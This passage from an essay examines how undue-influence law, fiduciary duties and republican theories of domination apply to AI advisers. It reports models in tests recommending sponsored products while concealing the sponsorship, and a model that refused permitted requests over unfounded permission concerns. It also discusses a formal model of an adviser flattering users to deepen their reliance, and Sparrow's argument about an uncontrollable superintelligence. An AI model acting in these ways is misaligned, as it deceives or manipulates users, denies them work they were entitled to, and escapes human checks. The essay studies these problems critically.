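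Mr Pritler's case gives some support to both views. Mrs Osborn couldn't have saved the gift by proving she had behaved well, which suggests that the court cared about the state he was in. But the court also relied on Lord Justice Bowen, who in Miss Allcard's case called the rule "a fetter placed on the conscience of the recipient" rather than a limit on what the giver may do.

The two views are easier to reconcile if a court can act to prevent exploitation without finding that it occurred. Bigwood (2026), in *Rescuing ‘Fiduciary’ Undue Influence Law in Australia?*, reads the traditional rule for relationships of trust this way. The person complaining must establish the risk of abuse, and the recipient must then show that the giver consented freely and with full information. Mr Buttress's case is good evidence for this reading. Most of the judges set the gift aside even though they accepted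 that the evidence didn't prove Mrs Johnson had misused her influence.

Bigwood thinks the High Court of Australia abandoned that approach in Ms Thorne's case. The majority there described the presumption as a way of proving, from common experience, that the weaker party didn't choose freely. A lower Australian court held in 2024 that the older approach had survived, but Bigwood isn't persuaded. He also quotes Birks and Chin's warning that using a term like "fiduciary" in this area "can only confuse".

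These views treat an honest adviser of overwhelming ability differently. On Birks and Chin's view, the question is whether the woman in the job case had her judgement impaired, even if the adviser was honest. If she reads the item-by-item comparison and weighs it with her usual good sense, the adviser hasn't impaired her judgement, however well it predicted her. But if she has relied on it so heavily that she no longer weighs what it tells her, a court could find her judgement impaired although the adviser did nothing wrong. This view has trouble with the steering adviser, which may send the same comparison without impairing her judgement.

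On the exploitation view, the clear adviser doesn't exert undue influence even if the woman defers to it completely, as long as it doesn't take advantage of her. The steering adviser may be exploiting her, depending on what it gains from her resignation, but someone would have to discover its selection rule to show this.

A preventive rule suits that difficulty best. Lord Justice Lindley explained that the presumption exists because courts have to protect people from influence in circumstances that make it impossible to prove. Under this rule, an honest adviser doesn't have to become less capable or stop forecasting, and has no gift to justify if it takes nothing of substance from the people who rely on it. The drawback is that the rule only applies to advisers who benefit or who bring about a benefit to someone else.

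### Applying the doctrine to AI

Courts have mostly applied the doctrine to influence between humans, as Paterson and Bant (2026) point out in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*. They observe that AI systems aren't sentient and don't understand the purposes they pursue, which humans define. They are concerned that the expertise and personal data that make these systems useful for decisions may also give them undue influence over their users.

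The doctrine fits best where the company behind an adviser sells something. Suppose a man has consulted an AI financial adviser about all his savings for two years. The adviser recommends an investment run by the company that owns the adviser, with fees four times the market rate, and he puts his pension into it. He can prove that he trusted the adviser with his finances, and the fees call for explanation. If a court treated the adviser's influence as the company's, the company would have to show that he chose freely. Evidence that he had read the fee table would help but might not be enough.

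A remedy of this kind matters in Britain because the EU's ban on manipulative AI doesn't apply there. *AI-Enabled Manipulative Techniques* (2026), an article on contract law, examines whether contracts that people sign because of such manipulation will be valid. It points out that people will keep signing them regardless of what the law prohibits. Fining a company is a separate remedy from releasing its customer from a contract, and the release may matter more to the customer.

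The adviser itself often gains nothing, but that does not necessarily rule out undue influence, because courts already deal with cases where one person has the influence and another gets the benefit. Bigwood describes an 85-year-old man, Mr Wu, who deferred to his wife on all financial matters. The couple gave their house in Canberra to a daughter living abroad. The court found that the wife's influence tainted the gift, and it restored half the house to him whether or not the daughter had known about that influence.

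The daughter had paid nothing. A business that gives something in return has more protection, unless it should have suspected undue influence from the circumstances. In a 2025 British case that Dutton and Brown discuss, a woman and her partner took out a joint mortgage, and about £40,000 of the loan paid off his debts. The Supreme Court held that this was enough to put the lender on inquiry, meaning it should have taken steps to check that she had really consented. By analogy, a firm that pays an AI adviser commission for each customer arguably ought to make similar checks, but no court seems to have decided this.

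A more serious problem is that the usual remedy for undue influence is to undo a gift or contract, and advice often leads to neither. If the woman resigns because of the 81 per cent answer, she has given the adviser nothing that a court could return. She has a contract with the new firm, but that firm never influenced her and had no reason to suspect that anyone else had. Tech Policy Press' *UK laws do not provide effective protection from chatbot harms* gives the example of an AI companion that gradually reinforces one ideology until its user's politics become more intolerant, which is not a change that a court can set aside.

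Equity traditionally acts on the conscience of the person who holds the property, so Lord Justice Bowen's explanation also makes little sense if the recipient is a machine with no conscience. But the company usually receives the property, not the AI, and a court can order the company to pay the money back. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin go further in a proposal that Marks discusses in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*. They would treat AI systems as "risky agents without intentions", which courts would judge by objective standards instead of a state of mind. Birks and Chin's view hardly needs this adjustment, since it concerns the judgement of the person being advised and not the adviser's motives.

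AI also changes the problem of proof. No one recorded what Mrs Johnson told Mr Buttress in her kitchen, but an AI company may hold a transcript of every conversation. A transcript would help a judge find threats, flattery or false statements, but the steering adviser's comparison would look innocent in it. The company can test for steering more easily than the user can, because it can run the same adviser on many clients. That is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the company once a transaction calls for explanation.

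### What happened when California widened its rules

Legislators could create a statutory presumption of undue influence for AI advisers. California has already widened its rules on undue influence, though for wills, trusts and elder abuse. It presumes undue influence when people leave property to certain recipients, such as a paid caregiver or the lawyer who drafted the document. It also lets people sue for elder abuse by undue influence, and those who prove bad faith may claim double damages and legal fees.

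The law professors David Horton and Reid Weisbord studied what followed and describe their results in *The New Undue Influence*, an ACTEC Foundation podcast for estate lawyers. They collected 6,817 California probate and trust matters and found 175 undue influence cases at trial level, 100 of which included a claim under the wider rules. Only nine reached a verdict. Judges sitting without a jury decided eight of those, and the alleged wrongdoer won every time. Nobody in the data set recovered double damages or any of the other new remedies.

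The rules seem to have affected settlements. Of the 175 cases, 121 settled, and Horton and Weisbord could see the terms of 57. For each of those, they divided what the challenger received by what he or she would have won at trial. Challengers who relied on the wider rules received a significantly larger share than those who relied only on the traditional law. They conclude that the rules make claims more valuable without necessarily encouraging frivolous ones.

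That is some evidence that a presumption can help people who never get a judgment. But it comes from fewer than half of the settlements, and people who invoked the wider rules may have had stronger cases. A defendant threatened with double damages may also pay more whether or not he did anything wrong, so larger settlements don't show that the rules identify undue influence more accurately. The study didn't measure whether the rules deterred anyone from attempting undue influence. Generalising from caregivers to AI companies is also risky. A caregiver may settle with a family because she can't afford a trial, while a company with millions of users can afford one and may fight hard to avoid setting a precedent.

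## Fiduciary duty as a response to unequal knowledge

A *fiduciary* is someone the law requires to act loyally for a person who has entrusted them with power or discretion. Lawyers owe this duty to clients, for example, and trustees owe it to beneficiaries. Courts usually consider undue influence only after somebody has made a gift or signed a contract, but fiduciary duties apply from the start of the relationship, and an adviser can breach them even if no gift or contract follows. These duties may therefore fit the job case better, since the woman could resign on her adviser's advice without giving it anything.

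Fiduciary relationships are unequal by nature, as *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) explains. The fiduciary has expertise that the client lacks, which leaves the client vulnerable. Fiduciary law limits what the fiduciary may do with this advantage but doesn't try to close the gap, because the client came for the expertise. In *Meinhard v. Salmon* (1928), the American judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that a trustee must meet a standard "stricter than the morals of the market place". In a TeachPrivacy post, the law professor Daniel Solove recalls that this passage led him to apply fiduciary ideas to companies that hold personal data.

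### What a fiduciary may not do

Suppose a widower asks a financial adviser where to invest $100,000. Two funds would suit him equally well, but one would pay the adviser a $2,000 commission. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, summarise the duties American law imposes on someone who acts for another person. The adviser must act solely for the widower, take no secret profit, tell him any facts that matter to the decision, and keep his information confidential. The adviser must also be competent and follow lawful instructions.

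If the adviser recommends the fund that pays the commission and doesn't disclose it, he breaches his duty even if both funds perform equally well. A court can make him hand over the $2,000 even though the widower has lost nothing. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) give a similar example in *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). A lawyer who trades shares on what she learned from a client is disloyal whether or not the client is harmed.

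This strictness is useful where knowledge is very unequal. The widower probably couldn't prove that the advice was bad, or that the adviser wouldn't have given it without the commission, and the court doesn't have to decide either question.

The adviser may keep the commission if the widower gives *informed consent*. He must know how much the adviser will earn, and should know that the other fund would suit him just as well. A sentence in the small print about possible payments from third parties wouldn't be enough.

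Consent protects people less well from an adviser that can model them much better than they can model it, because it could predict which honest description of its commission would get them to sign. Genasci Smith and colleagues raise the more ordinary problem that disclosure helps only people who have the time, attention and skill to assess it, and who can go elsewhere if they dislike the terms. People who use an AI agent may also never see the options it rejected. Their brief therefore asks for limits on what companies may do as well as on what they may hide.

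### When a gap in ability creates duties

On the fiduciary view, an adviser's superior ability helps to give the adviser duties, and the advice becomes wrongful when the adviser breaches them, not because of the ability itself. A financial adviser who praises a fund to a client without mentioning that he owns part of the company that runs it has breached a fiduciary duty. A man at a party who does the same may be behaving badly, but he has probably breached no such duty.

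These duties come from inequality and trust together, so the gap in knowledge isn't enough to create them. If a stranger overhears the financial adviser in a café and buys the fund, the adviser owes him nothing, however little he knows about investing. Solove quotes the legal scholar Ethan Leib, who thinks fiduciary relationships rest on deep trust and make one side subordinate or vulnerable to the other.

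Getting to know a client better doesn't make a fiduciary less loyal. A financial adviser who never learned that a widowed client panics when markets fall would be careless.

Suppose the adviser in the job case is a fiduciary. The clear adviser breaches no duty by sending the item-by-item comparison, however well it predicts the woman's response. The steering adviser is disloyal if it sends the same comparison because it wants her to leave for reasons of its own, even if nobody pays it. The adviser that hides the new firm's debts for the woman's own good may have loyal motives, but it still breaches its duty to disclose, because the debts matter to her decision. This last case is harder for some other theories of manipulation.

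### Information fiduciaries and their critics

The Canadian legal scholar Ian Kerr suggested in 2001 that some internet service providers already had a fiduciary relationship with their users. Jack Balkin later made the idea influential. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*, Balkin (2015) calls someone an *information fiduciary* if their relationship with another person gives them special duties regarding that person's information.

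His reason is an imbalance similar to the modelling asymmetry. Many online companies keep their operations secret and encourage users to trust them, while users can't monitor what the companies do with users' information. Balkin and Zittrain write in a joint article that these businesses can monitor us much better than we can monitor them.

Balkin accepts that the duties may be more limited than a doctor's or a lawyer's. *How to Exercise the Power You Didn't Ask For*, an article on Zittrain's website (2018), gives an example of where the limit might fall. A company could still show dog food advertisements to dog owners, but it couldn't promote payday loans.

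Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, doubt that the fiduciary model suits companies such as Facebook. They describe the main problem as divided loyalty. Facebook's directors already owe fiduciary duties to shareholders, and what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders. Advertisers pay Facebook and users don't, so the company has little financial reason to put users first. Facebook also doesn't exercise professional judgement for its users as a doctor does for patients, and most users don't know enough about how it uses their data to consent to it. Khan and Pozen also fear that the fiduciary label would make lawmakers complacent about these companies' market power.

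Tuch (2020), in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, replies that the conflict with shareholders is an illusion. Delaware corporate law, which governs many large American companies, requires directors to keep the company within the law, even if breaking it would be more profitable. A director who deliberately ignores the company's legal obligations can be personally liable. So if a statute gave users a right to loyalty, directors would have to respect it, as they do safety rules. Financial companies already have both shareholders and duties to clients.

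Tuch argues convincingly that a company could lawfully put users first. But a company that profits from doing otherwise has a reason to read its duties as narrowly as possible. A general duty to serve users' best interests gives it much more room to do so than a ban on undisclosed commissions. Tuch accepts that supporters of the model need to be more specific about what the duties would cover and how demanding they would be.

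Some of Khan and Pozen's objections are weaker when the company offers an AI adviser. Facebook could connect the woman to her friends without knowing her worries about money, but an adviser needs to know them to advise her well, and it does exercise judgement for her. Marks argues that the information fiduciary proposal failed because platforms lacked a defined purpose, real delegation from users and the vulnerability that comes from trust. He thinks companies now create all three by marketing AI systems as advisers and therapists.

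The business model may also be better if users pay for the adviser themselves. But a company funded by subscriptions still gains when people keep coming back, whether or not the advice helps them. Erickson would let a company pursue engagement only where it doesn't conflict with the user's interests.

### Who would owe the duty for an AI adviser

Courts and legislators would gain little by placing the duty on the AI system itself. It has no legal personality and no money to pay damages, as Genasci Smith and colleagues point out. Cheong and colleagues add that it has no reputation or liberty to lose, so the threat of liability can't deter it. Anyone who wants AI advice to carry a duty of loyalty therefore has to decide which of the people and companies behind the system should owe that duty.

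Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would hold those who design, train and use AI programs responsible. They think replacing a person with a machine should not reduce the care anyone owes. If a financial advisory firm replaced its staff with an AI that advised the widower, the firm would still owe him the highest standard of care.

They also propose that the law presume AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what they do. This presumption is useful when a company claims that its software never meant any harm, but it works oddly for an adviser that can foresee nearly everything. The clear adviser knows that its answer may well lead the woman to resign, so a court might presume that it intended her resignation as much as the steering adviser did. The company would be liable only if it had also fallen short of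 the care it owed. But the court would have to distinguish the two advisers by how the company built and tested them, rather than by what they intended.

Marks objects that Ayres and Balkin don't explain when fiduciary standards apply. He says a court should look at how a company markets and designs the system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how users rely on it. If these create a fiduciary relationship, the duty falls on the *deployer*, the company that puts the system in front of the user. The system's own words can help create the duty. If a general chatbot assured the woman that it was on her side and would look after her career, its deployer might owe her loyalty even if no advertisement had promised it.

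Marks would not let companies escape these duties through standard terms of service, which would be a large change. In *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood (2026) surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none included a duty of loyalty. Google told users in its terms not to rely on its services for professional advice. Greenwood proposes that companies that build agents on top of these models should promise specific duties by contract, such as never letting a seller's payment influence a recommendation without disclosing it. These voluntary contracts would protect only the customers of companies willing to offer them. Companies that sell software to law firms already accept limited duties of this sort, because lawyers need to keep client information privileged.

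Under the Stanford brief's proposal, published in August 2026, both developers and deployers would owe the duty. They would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence an agent's decisions, and they couldn't steer users towards their own products in ways that materially harm the users' interests. They would need informed consent to use a user's data for anything except carrying out that user's instructions, and express consent before the agent took certain high-stakes actions, such as some financial ones. Senator Mark Warner's draft bill, proposed in June 2026, would similarly ban agents from benefiting their provider "to the detriment of the user".

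Genasci Smith and colleagues limit the fiduciary duty to agents that act on a user's behalf with delegated authority. An agent that booked the woman's travel to an interview would qualify, but an adviser that only answered her question about resigning might not, even though the answer matters far more to her than the price of the ticket. Marks's test, which is based on trust and reliance, covers her case more easily.

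| Proposal | Who would owe the duty | When it would arise |
|---|---|---|
| Balkin | Online companies that hold people's data | When users have to trust a company they can't monitor |
| Ayres and Balkin | Those who design, train or use the AI | When the AI does a fiduciary's work |
| Marks | The deployer | When marketing, design, the AI's own conduct and users' reliance create a relationship of trust |
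| Greenwood | The company that sells the agent | When it accepts the duty by contract |
| Genasci Smith and colleagues | Developers and deployers | When the agent acts for a user with delegated authority |

The choice between developer and deployer matters when they are different companies. Suppose a careers website runs the woman's adviser on a model from an AI developer. If the website tells the adviser to favour employers who pay for listings, the website is plainly the disloyal party. But if the developer trained the model to favour its own business partners, the website may know no more about this than the woman does. The law firm ZwillGen suggests that duties should fall on whoever can control the risk, and notes that developers control a model's core behaviour while operators control its permissions. This suggestion favours the brief's approach over a duty on the deployer alone. Cheong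 and colleagues are more pessimistic, because they think so many companies shape an AI agent's behaviour that it may be impossible to prove which of them caused a particular harm.

Writers also disagree about whether courts can impose a fiduciary duty without new legislation. Marks thinks they can, because judges have always recognised new fiduciary relationships by examining the facts. Genasci Smith and colleagues think the common law probably won't impose the duty, because an agency relationship requires the user to have direct control over the agent's actions. But their argument is about agency law, while Marks relies on a broader category of trust relationships. A court could agree that the careers website isn't the woman's legal agent and still find that it owes her loyalty.

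### Checking an adviser that has no human peers

A client who thinks her lawyer settled a claim for too little can ask another lawyer to testify about what a competent lawyer would have done. The judge, also a lawyer, can follow the argument. Cheong and colleagues point out that AI agents have no comparable professional standard.

Human experts could supply one, but only while the adviser is about as good as they are. If it were much better, their disagreement wouldn't prove that it had been careless, because it might have seen something they missed. It could also perform far below its ability and still outperform every expert, so nobody would notice the lapse. Putting a human professional between the adviser and the client may not help much. Wolk (2026) observes in *How To Reconcile AI Opacity And Advisers' Fiduciary Duties* that the standards for investment advisers assume that human judgement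 drives every recommendation. A professional who passes on advice he can't assess is exercising hardly any judgement.

Judges already decide cases about operations they couldn't perform. Their lack of expertise affects the duty of care much more than the rules on conflicts and secret profits. An investigator can find a $2,000 commission in a company's accounts without understanding why the adviser preferred one fund to another.

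Disloyalty is harder to find when no payment depends on the particular answer. Cheong and colleagues cite tests in which Wu and colleagues had 23 language models recommend products. Most of the models chose sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. They also promoted payday loans when their system prompts, the standing instructions from an operator, told them to. They left out information and slanted the presentation, but did not explicitly lie. An investigator can read an operator's written instruction, but would have to compare a model's answers to many clients to find a preference that came from training and that nobody wrote down.

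Users can't easily do this for themselves. The Regulatory Review's *With Great Power Comes Great Loyalty* notes that they have no way to compare what they see online with what other people see. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that each user's loss would usually be too small to justify a lawsuit, even if she discovered it. They want companies to report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. That would help when an agent deletes somebody's emails, but a company can't report steering it hasn't noticed.

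### Loyal answers that lead to different lives

Peter, the hydrologist torn between a dam project abroad and his daughters at home, would endorse either choice depending on which he thought about first. Suppose his adviser earns nothing from his decision, has no agenda of its own, and can foresee which order of topics would send him abroad and which would keep him at home. The duty of loyalty forbids it to choose an order for its own benefit, but doesn't determine which order it should choose.

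In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), the law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog argue that loyalty means acting in people's best interests rather than obeying them. They explain on Oxford Law Blogs (2020) that the duty would mainly prohibit designs and uses of data that conflict with those interests. This standard works well enough against a company that wants to exploit someone's data. It doesn't settle Peter's case, because his own interests conflict. Obedience doesn't settle it either, since he hasn't decided what he wants the adviser to help him do.

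Human fiduciaries can often avoid this problem because the client brings a goal. A lawyer handling a house purchase doesn't have to decide whether her client should live in that town. A financial adviser can explain that a client could retire at 60 on $30,000 a year or at 67 on $42,000, and leave the choice to her. But people who ask an AI adviser what to do with their lives are often asking for help choosing the goal itself.

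A defender of the fiduciary view could say that Peter's adviser should do what the financial adviser does. Its duty to disclose would require it to tell him that the order of the conversation is likely to affect his decision. It could also foresee the effects of telling him, but it would be hard to accuse it of manipulating him, because it would have hidden nothing important and would have no stake in the result.

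But several selection rules would satisfy a duty of loyalty equally well. The adviser could give Peter the clearest answer, or the one that changes his mind least, or it could ask him questions until he reached a view of his own. Someone at the company has to choose among these rules, and the choice will affect many people in Peter's position. Some philosophers think such power is objectionable even when its holder uses it well, and a duty of loyalty doesn't address that objection.

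Erickson discusses a simpler conflict, in which a user asks for tips on the best vape. He thinks a fiduciary adviser could answer and warn of the risks, because it isn't a moral authority. When it should stop helping would depend on factors like how severe and likely the harm is and whether it affects other people. Those factors help when one option is clearly bad for the person, but neither of Peter's options is.

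An adviser could also be so cautious about overstepping that it failed to help at all. Greenwood gave GPT-4o mini, a small and now dated model, a contract that set out its duties, and tested it on 40 consumer scenarios. Another language model judged that it had behaved as a fiduciary should in 33 of them. In some of the others, it declined requests within its authority because of unfounded concerns about permission. The model passed both scenarios that checked for conflicts of interest, but two scenarios are too few to reveal much about how it handles them.

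## Dependence and domination when the advice is good

Suppose the woman in the job case keeps going back to the clear adviser. Over ten years she asks it about her mortgage, her father's care and whether to marry, and each time it gives her the clearest honest answer it can. It earns no commission and has no agenda, so it meets any reasonable duty of loyalty. By now she has stopped checking what it tells her and would struggle badly without it. She may still have grounds for complaint, because the adviser could mislead her whenever it chose and neither she nor anyone else could stop it. She therefore depends on its continued goodwill for her decisions to go well.

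This complaint is about *domination*, which means being subject to someone's unchecked power to interfere in your choices, whether or not they use it. The complaint therefore doesn't depend on finding a bad answer in the ten years.

### The kindly master

The idea comes from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy that goes back to ancient Rome. Its standard example is a group of slaves whose master means well. He has a legal right to whip them whenever he likes, but he mostly leaves them alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of republicanism, anyone who thinks freedom is simply the absence of interference has to accept that these slaves have a good deal of it. Many people find that hard to believe. The philosopher Philip Pettit, the best-known modern defender of the tradition, said in an interview with Persuasion that for the Romans, having a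 master made someone unfree. By that standard, the slaves in the example are unfree even though their master is gentle.

According to Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026), one agent dominates another in a choice if it has the power to interfere in that choice more or less at will. Interfering means removing an option, replacing it with a different one (usually by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire an employee for speaking out about the government but lets her say what she likes at election time. She can speak only because the employer permits it, so she has latitude but not liberty.

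An adviser that can only talk can't remove the woman's options or attach penalties to them, but it can misrepresent them. Pettit counts both deceiving someone and manipulating her understanding of an option as misrepresentation. If the adviser can misrepresent her options at will, it has one of the powers that make someone a master.

On Pettit's account, an agent must know about its power over someone in order to dominate them. A charming friend who has no idea how easily he could talk the woman into things doesn't dominate her. The adviser does know, because it can forecast her response to each answer, so the modelling asymmetry also matters as the source of this knowledge. The woman doesn't have to know about the adviser's power to be dominated. Someone who discovers only years later that another person could have interfered in her life at will was already unfree at the time.

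The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that Pettit's account makes domination inescapable, since any group of strangers could in principle band together against you. Pettit replies that you are dominated only if an existing agent can interfere with you now. The mere possibility that some agent will one day be able to is not enough. The adviser the woman has relied on for ten years already has this power over her, while an adviser she has never consulted might come to have it.

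Pettit doesn't demand perfect protection either. He thinks people are secure enough if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, and social norms can provide some of that security where the law doesn't. So a specialist doesn't dominate his patient merely because she can't check his diagnosis. Another doctor could read the same scan, and the specialist could lose his licence for lying about it.

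### Would a friendly AI still be a master?

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that computers might one day take control and that, if we were lucky, they might keep us as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's theory to explain what would be wrong with that. Many people who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field, focus on making it care about us. Sparrow argues that even if they succeeded, we would be its slaves, because, like a well-treated pet, we would be free only as long as our master allowed it.

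One reply is that a friendly AI would interfere only for our good, perhaps after asking us what we wanted. Sparrow answers that power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". Those who hold power must justify their actions in terms that others can accept, and the others must be able to stop them if unconvinced. Citizens can ultimately overthrow their government, but writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could outwit any attempt to restrain it, so only its own wishes would protect us. Sparrow also expects people to pander to it, as pets do to their owners, in case its mood changes.

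If the gap is wide enough, the more powerful party may be unable to justify itself to the weaker one. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans who sincerely want to do whatever ants would want. They set up a council to decide whether the ants would like some ants to travel at close to the speed of light. The council has to guess, because asking the ants has proved hopeless. However well it guesses, the ants can't contest its decision. The woman isn't in this position as long as her adviser can explain the new firm's debts to her and she can argue back.

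Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies to Sparrow that the same reasoning would give us grounds to hope that God doesn't exist. A perfectly good God could also interfere with us at will, and we could neither overthrow him nor look him in the eye as equals. Luck thinks anyone who hopes such a God exists must reject one of Sparrow's premises, and he suggests rejecting the one about freedom. Perhaps we should want to be as free as possible except where somebody would be right to interfere. He imagines a decadent future humanity deciding to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. A friendly AI that could stop the attack would dominate humanity, but that future would be better than one in which the AI couldn't act.

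Luck accepts that people would lose some freedom and denies only that the loss would be bad. His example is persuasive because the AI protects the aliens, but it gives much less support to unchecked power over the woman's choice of job, which threatens nobody. Luck also compares the AI to a parent, but he concedes that children's vulnerabilities can justify dominating them when dominating adults would be wrong. And he isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to hold such power.

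Sparrow's argument is about machines that nobody can switch off. An adviser has less power, because the woman can stop consulting it, ask someone else or do the opposite of what it recommends. She can easily do any of this after one conversation about one job, but after ten years it may be possible only in theory, because the adviser has the history of every decision she has made and she no longer trusts her own judgement. Her reliance has then become *dependence*, meaning that it is hard to withdraw or check. Superior ability alone doesn't make the adviser her master, though it might if she is also dependent on the adviser.

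### Parents, therapists and spiritual guides

People accept unequal power in many relationships they value. Kolodny's own theory is about *subordination*, in which one person ranks beneath another. Pettit reports Kolodny's list of factors that make such inequality less objectionable or even harmless. The inequality may be brief, limited to one part of life, or easy to escape. It may be subject to rules that treat both parties as equals, or exist within a relationship that is equal at a deeper level. Kolodny thinks only human beings can subordinate one another, so an AI adviser couldn't make the woman its inferior, although the people who run it might make her theirs. The list is still a useful test of how much she has to fear from the adviser.

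A six-year-old didn't choose his mother, can't leave her and depends on her for almost everything. According to *A puzzle of liberal childrearing*, power that is unequal, unchosen and almost impossible to escape is dominating. Gheaus (2021), in *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination*, accepts that parenting as we know it dominates children but argues that eliminating all of this domination would involve an unacceptable loss. Children need care and intimacy, and no one can provide these without having some power over them. She concludes that parents should have no more power than good child-rearing requires. Other adults can help to limit it by forming close and lasting relationships with the child. A commenter on Gheaus's *Having slaves and raising children* also suggests compulsory public education and teaching children to think for themselves, and Gheaus agrees that both could help.

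The boy's dependence is also easier to accept because he will outgrow it. If his mother does her job well, by the age of thirty he can predict her about as well as she predicts him, and he ignores much of her advice. An AI adviser could foster some of the same independence. When the woman asks about her next job offer, it could ask for her own assessment first, point out what she has missed, and do less of the work each time. Eventually she might compare offers perfectly well alone. But she would not become the adviser's equal, as a child becomes his parents' equal. It could still predict her far better than she could predict it, so she could become independent only by learning to do without it.

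A therapist's relationship with a patient is closer to the job case, because the modelling asymmetry is part of the treatment. The patient describes his fears and his marriage to someone who tells him little about herself, and she may see why he does things before he does. He can accept this partly because the treatment has a purpose, usually takes about an hour a week, and normally ends. The therapist may also discuss her cases with a more experienced colleague, and where the profession is regulated, she can lose the right to practise.

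An AI adviser could also set an end date, for example by agreeing with the woman to have six conversations about the job and then declining to reopen the question unless something had changed. But the company might lose a subscriber, and she could open another app at three in the morning. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Situating Vulnerability* that the harm in such relationships usually comes from the pattern of exchanges rather than any one reply. A system designed to comfort people may make them more dependent. Making it sound colder wouldn't solve this, because a brisk list of options can do the same harm as a sympathetic reply if either is available without limit. If the paper is right, a company that removes the warm phrases but encourages people to consult the adviser every night hasn't reproduced what makes therapy safe.

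Outside reviewers could also supervise the adviser. With the woman's consent, they could read everything it told her, whereas a therapist's supervisor usually hears only the therapist's account. But a therapist's supervisor is a peer, and these reviewers would be far less capable than the adviser.

The spiritual guide is the hardest case to defend on these grounds. A follower may stay for life without ever expecting to become the guide's equal, and often no outside body supervises the guide. Some followers see giving up their own judgement as the purpose of the relationship. When such a relationship is acceptable, it may be because the guide answers to something the follower can consult for herself, such as a scripture, a written rule or the older members of the community. She should also be able to leave without losing everything. Miss Allcard was free to leave her sisterhood, but she had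 already given its head her property. A follower whose friends all belong to the group may find it just as hard to leave, even if she has kept her money.

An AI adviser could act like the better kind of guide by showing the woman its sources, sending her to people who disagree with it, and letting her take her records to a competitor. But nobody else hears what it tells her, so she lacks the safeguard of other followers, who even in a small congregation may notice when a guide's teaching changes.

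### A model of growing reliance

An adviser doesn't have to set out to make someone dependent. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, uses a mathematical model to show how dependence could result from trying to win a person's approval. His adviser can only send messages. Reliance, *e*, is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. If *e* is 0.3, she does what the adviser recommends three times in ten, and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. After each message, reliance becomes

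(1 − d)e + h(1 − e)

where *h* is how far the message builds reliance and *d* is how fast reliance fades. The factor (1 − e) means that a message adds less reliance when there is less left to gain.

In each round the adviser chooses between a helpful answer, which builds no reliance, and a slightly less useful message that builds some, perhaps by flattering her. Because it is less useful, the second message earns 0.1 less immediate approval. Approval also rises by 1 for each unit of reliance, because someone who already defers to the adviser questions its answers less and rates them higher. The adviser tries to maximise its total approval over time. Its *discount factor* is the weight it gives to approval in the next round relative to approval now, so a patient adviser has a factor close to 1.

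Suppose that *h* is 0.01 for the flattering message and that reliance never fades. If reliance starts at zero, one such message permanently raises it by 0.01, which adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.9, those later gains total 0.01 × 0.9/0.1, or 0.09. That is less than the 0.1 the adviser gives up by flattering, so it gives only helpful answers. With a factor of 0.95, the gains total 0.19, so the adviser does better by flattering. The gains equal the loss at a factor of about 0.909.

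As reliance grows, each further message brings a smaller gain. With a discount factor of 0.95, the gain is 0.19 × (1 − e), where e is reliance, and it falls to 0.1 when reliance reaches about 0.474. The adviser takes 64 rounds to raise reliance from zero to that level. The first and last rows of the table are calculated with the same formulas but other discount factors.

| Discount factor | Value of the first flattering message, before its cost of 0.1 | Reliance at which flattery stops paying | Rounds of flattery from zero |
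|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.09 | It never pays | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.474 | 64 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.899 | 229 |

After the 64th round the adviser always gives helpful answers, and because reliance doesn't fade, the person keeps following nearly half of them automatically. An inspector who arrived in round 65 would find only good advice. But if reliance faded by 5 per cent each round, the threshold would rise to about 0.952, and an adviser with a factor of 0.95 would never start flattering anyone.

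Oberman connects the model to Pettit by measuring a person's power as what she can guarantee herself whatever advice she receives. In his simplest example, she repeatedly chooses between a hard task she values and an easy one she doesn't. Alone, she would always choose the hard one. With reliance at 0.474, she can guarantee only about 53 per cent of the value she could secure alone, because the adviser could direct her to the easy task the rest of the time. If the adviser always recommended the hard task, she would lose nothing in practice, but her guarantee would be just as low, which would put her in much the same position as the slave with the kindly master.

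The model leaves out a person who reasons from the advice. Oberman's example is a driver who receives an unexpected direction, infers that there must be traffic ahead, and works out a different route, using the advice without following it. The woman might likewise read that the new firm's debts fall due in March and decide to ask for a later start date, which the adviser never suggested. Oberman shows that someone who can respond like this can guarantee at least as much as the person in his model, so his figures may overstate the woman's loss. The two can guarantee the same amount at zero reliance, when the adviser's messages have no effect on what happens, and at full reliance, when neither ever acts on her own conclusions.

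Rational persuasion gives a person reasons to weigh, but the person in the model either obeys a message or ignores it, which is a serious omission in a model of advice. The model therefore describes someone who has stopped thinking about advice better than it explains how an ordinary client becomes that person. Oberman acknowledges that it also omits changes in what the client wants and the loss of skills the client no longer uses.

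Oberman's calculation treats the helpful answer as building no reliance, which conflicts with the example he uses to introduce the model. In that example, someone stops checking an assistant's driving directions because they are usually right, and a year later can't reconstruct the route alone. An honest adviser might therefore make people dependent without ever flattering them, and the 0.909 threshold wouldn't apply to it. The numbers are also illustrative, and nobody has measured how much one message increases a real person's reliance.

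### What people's conversations with Claude show

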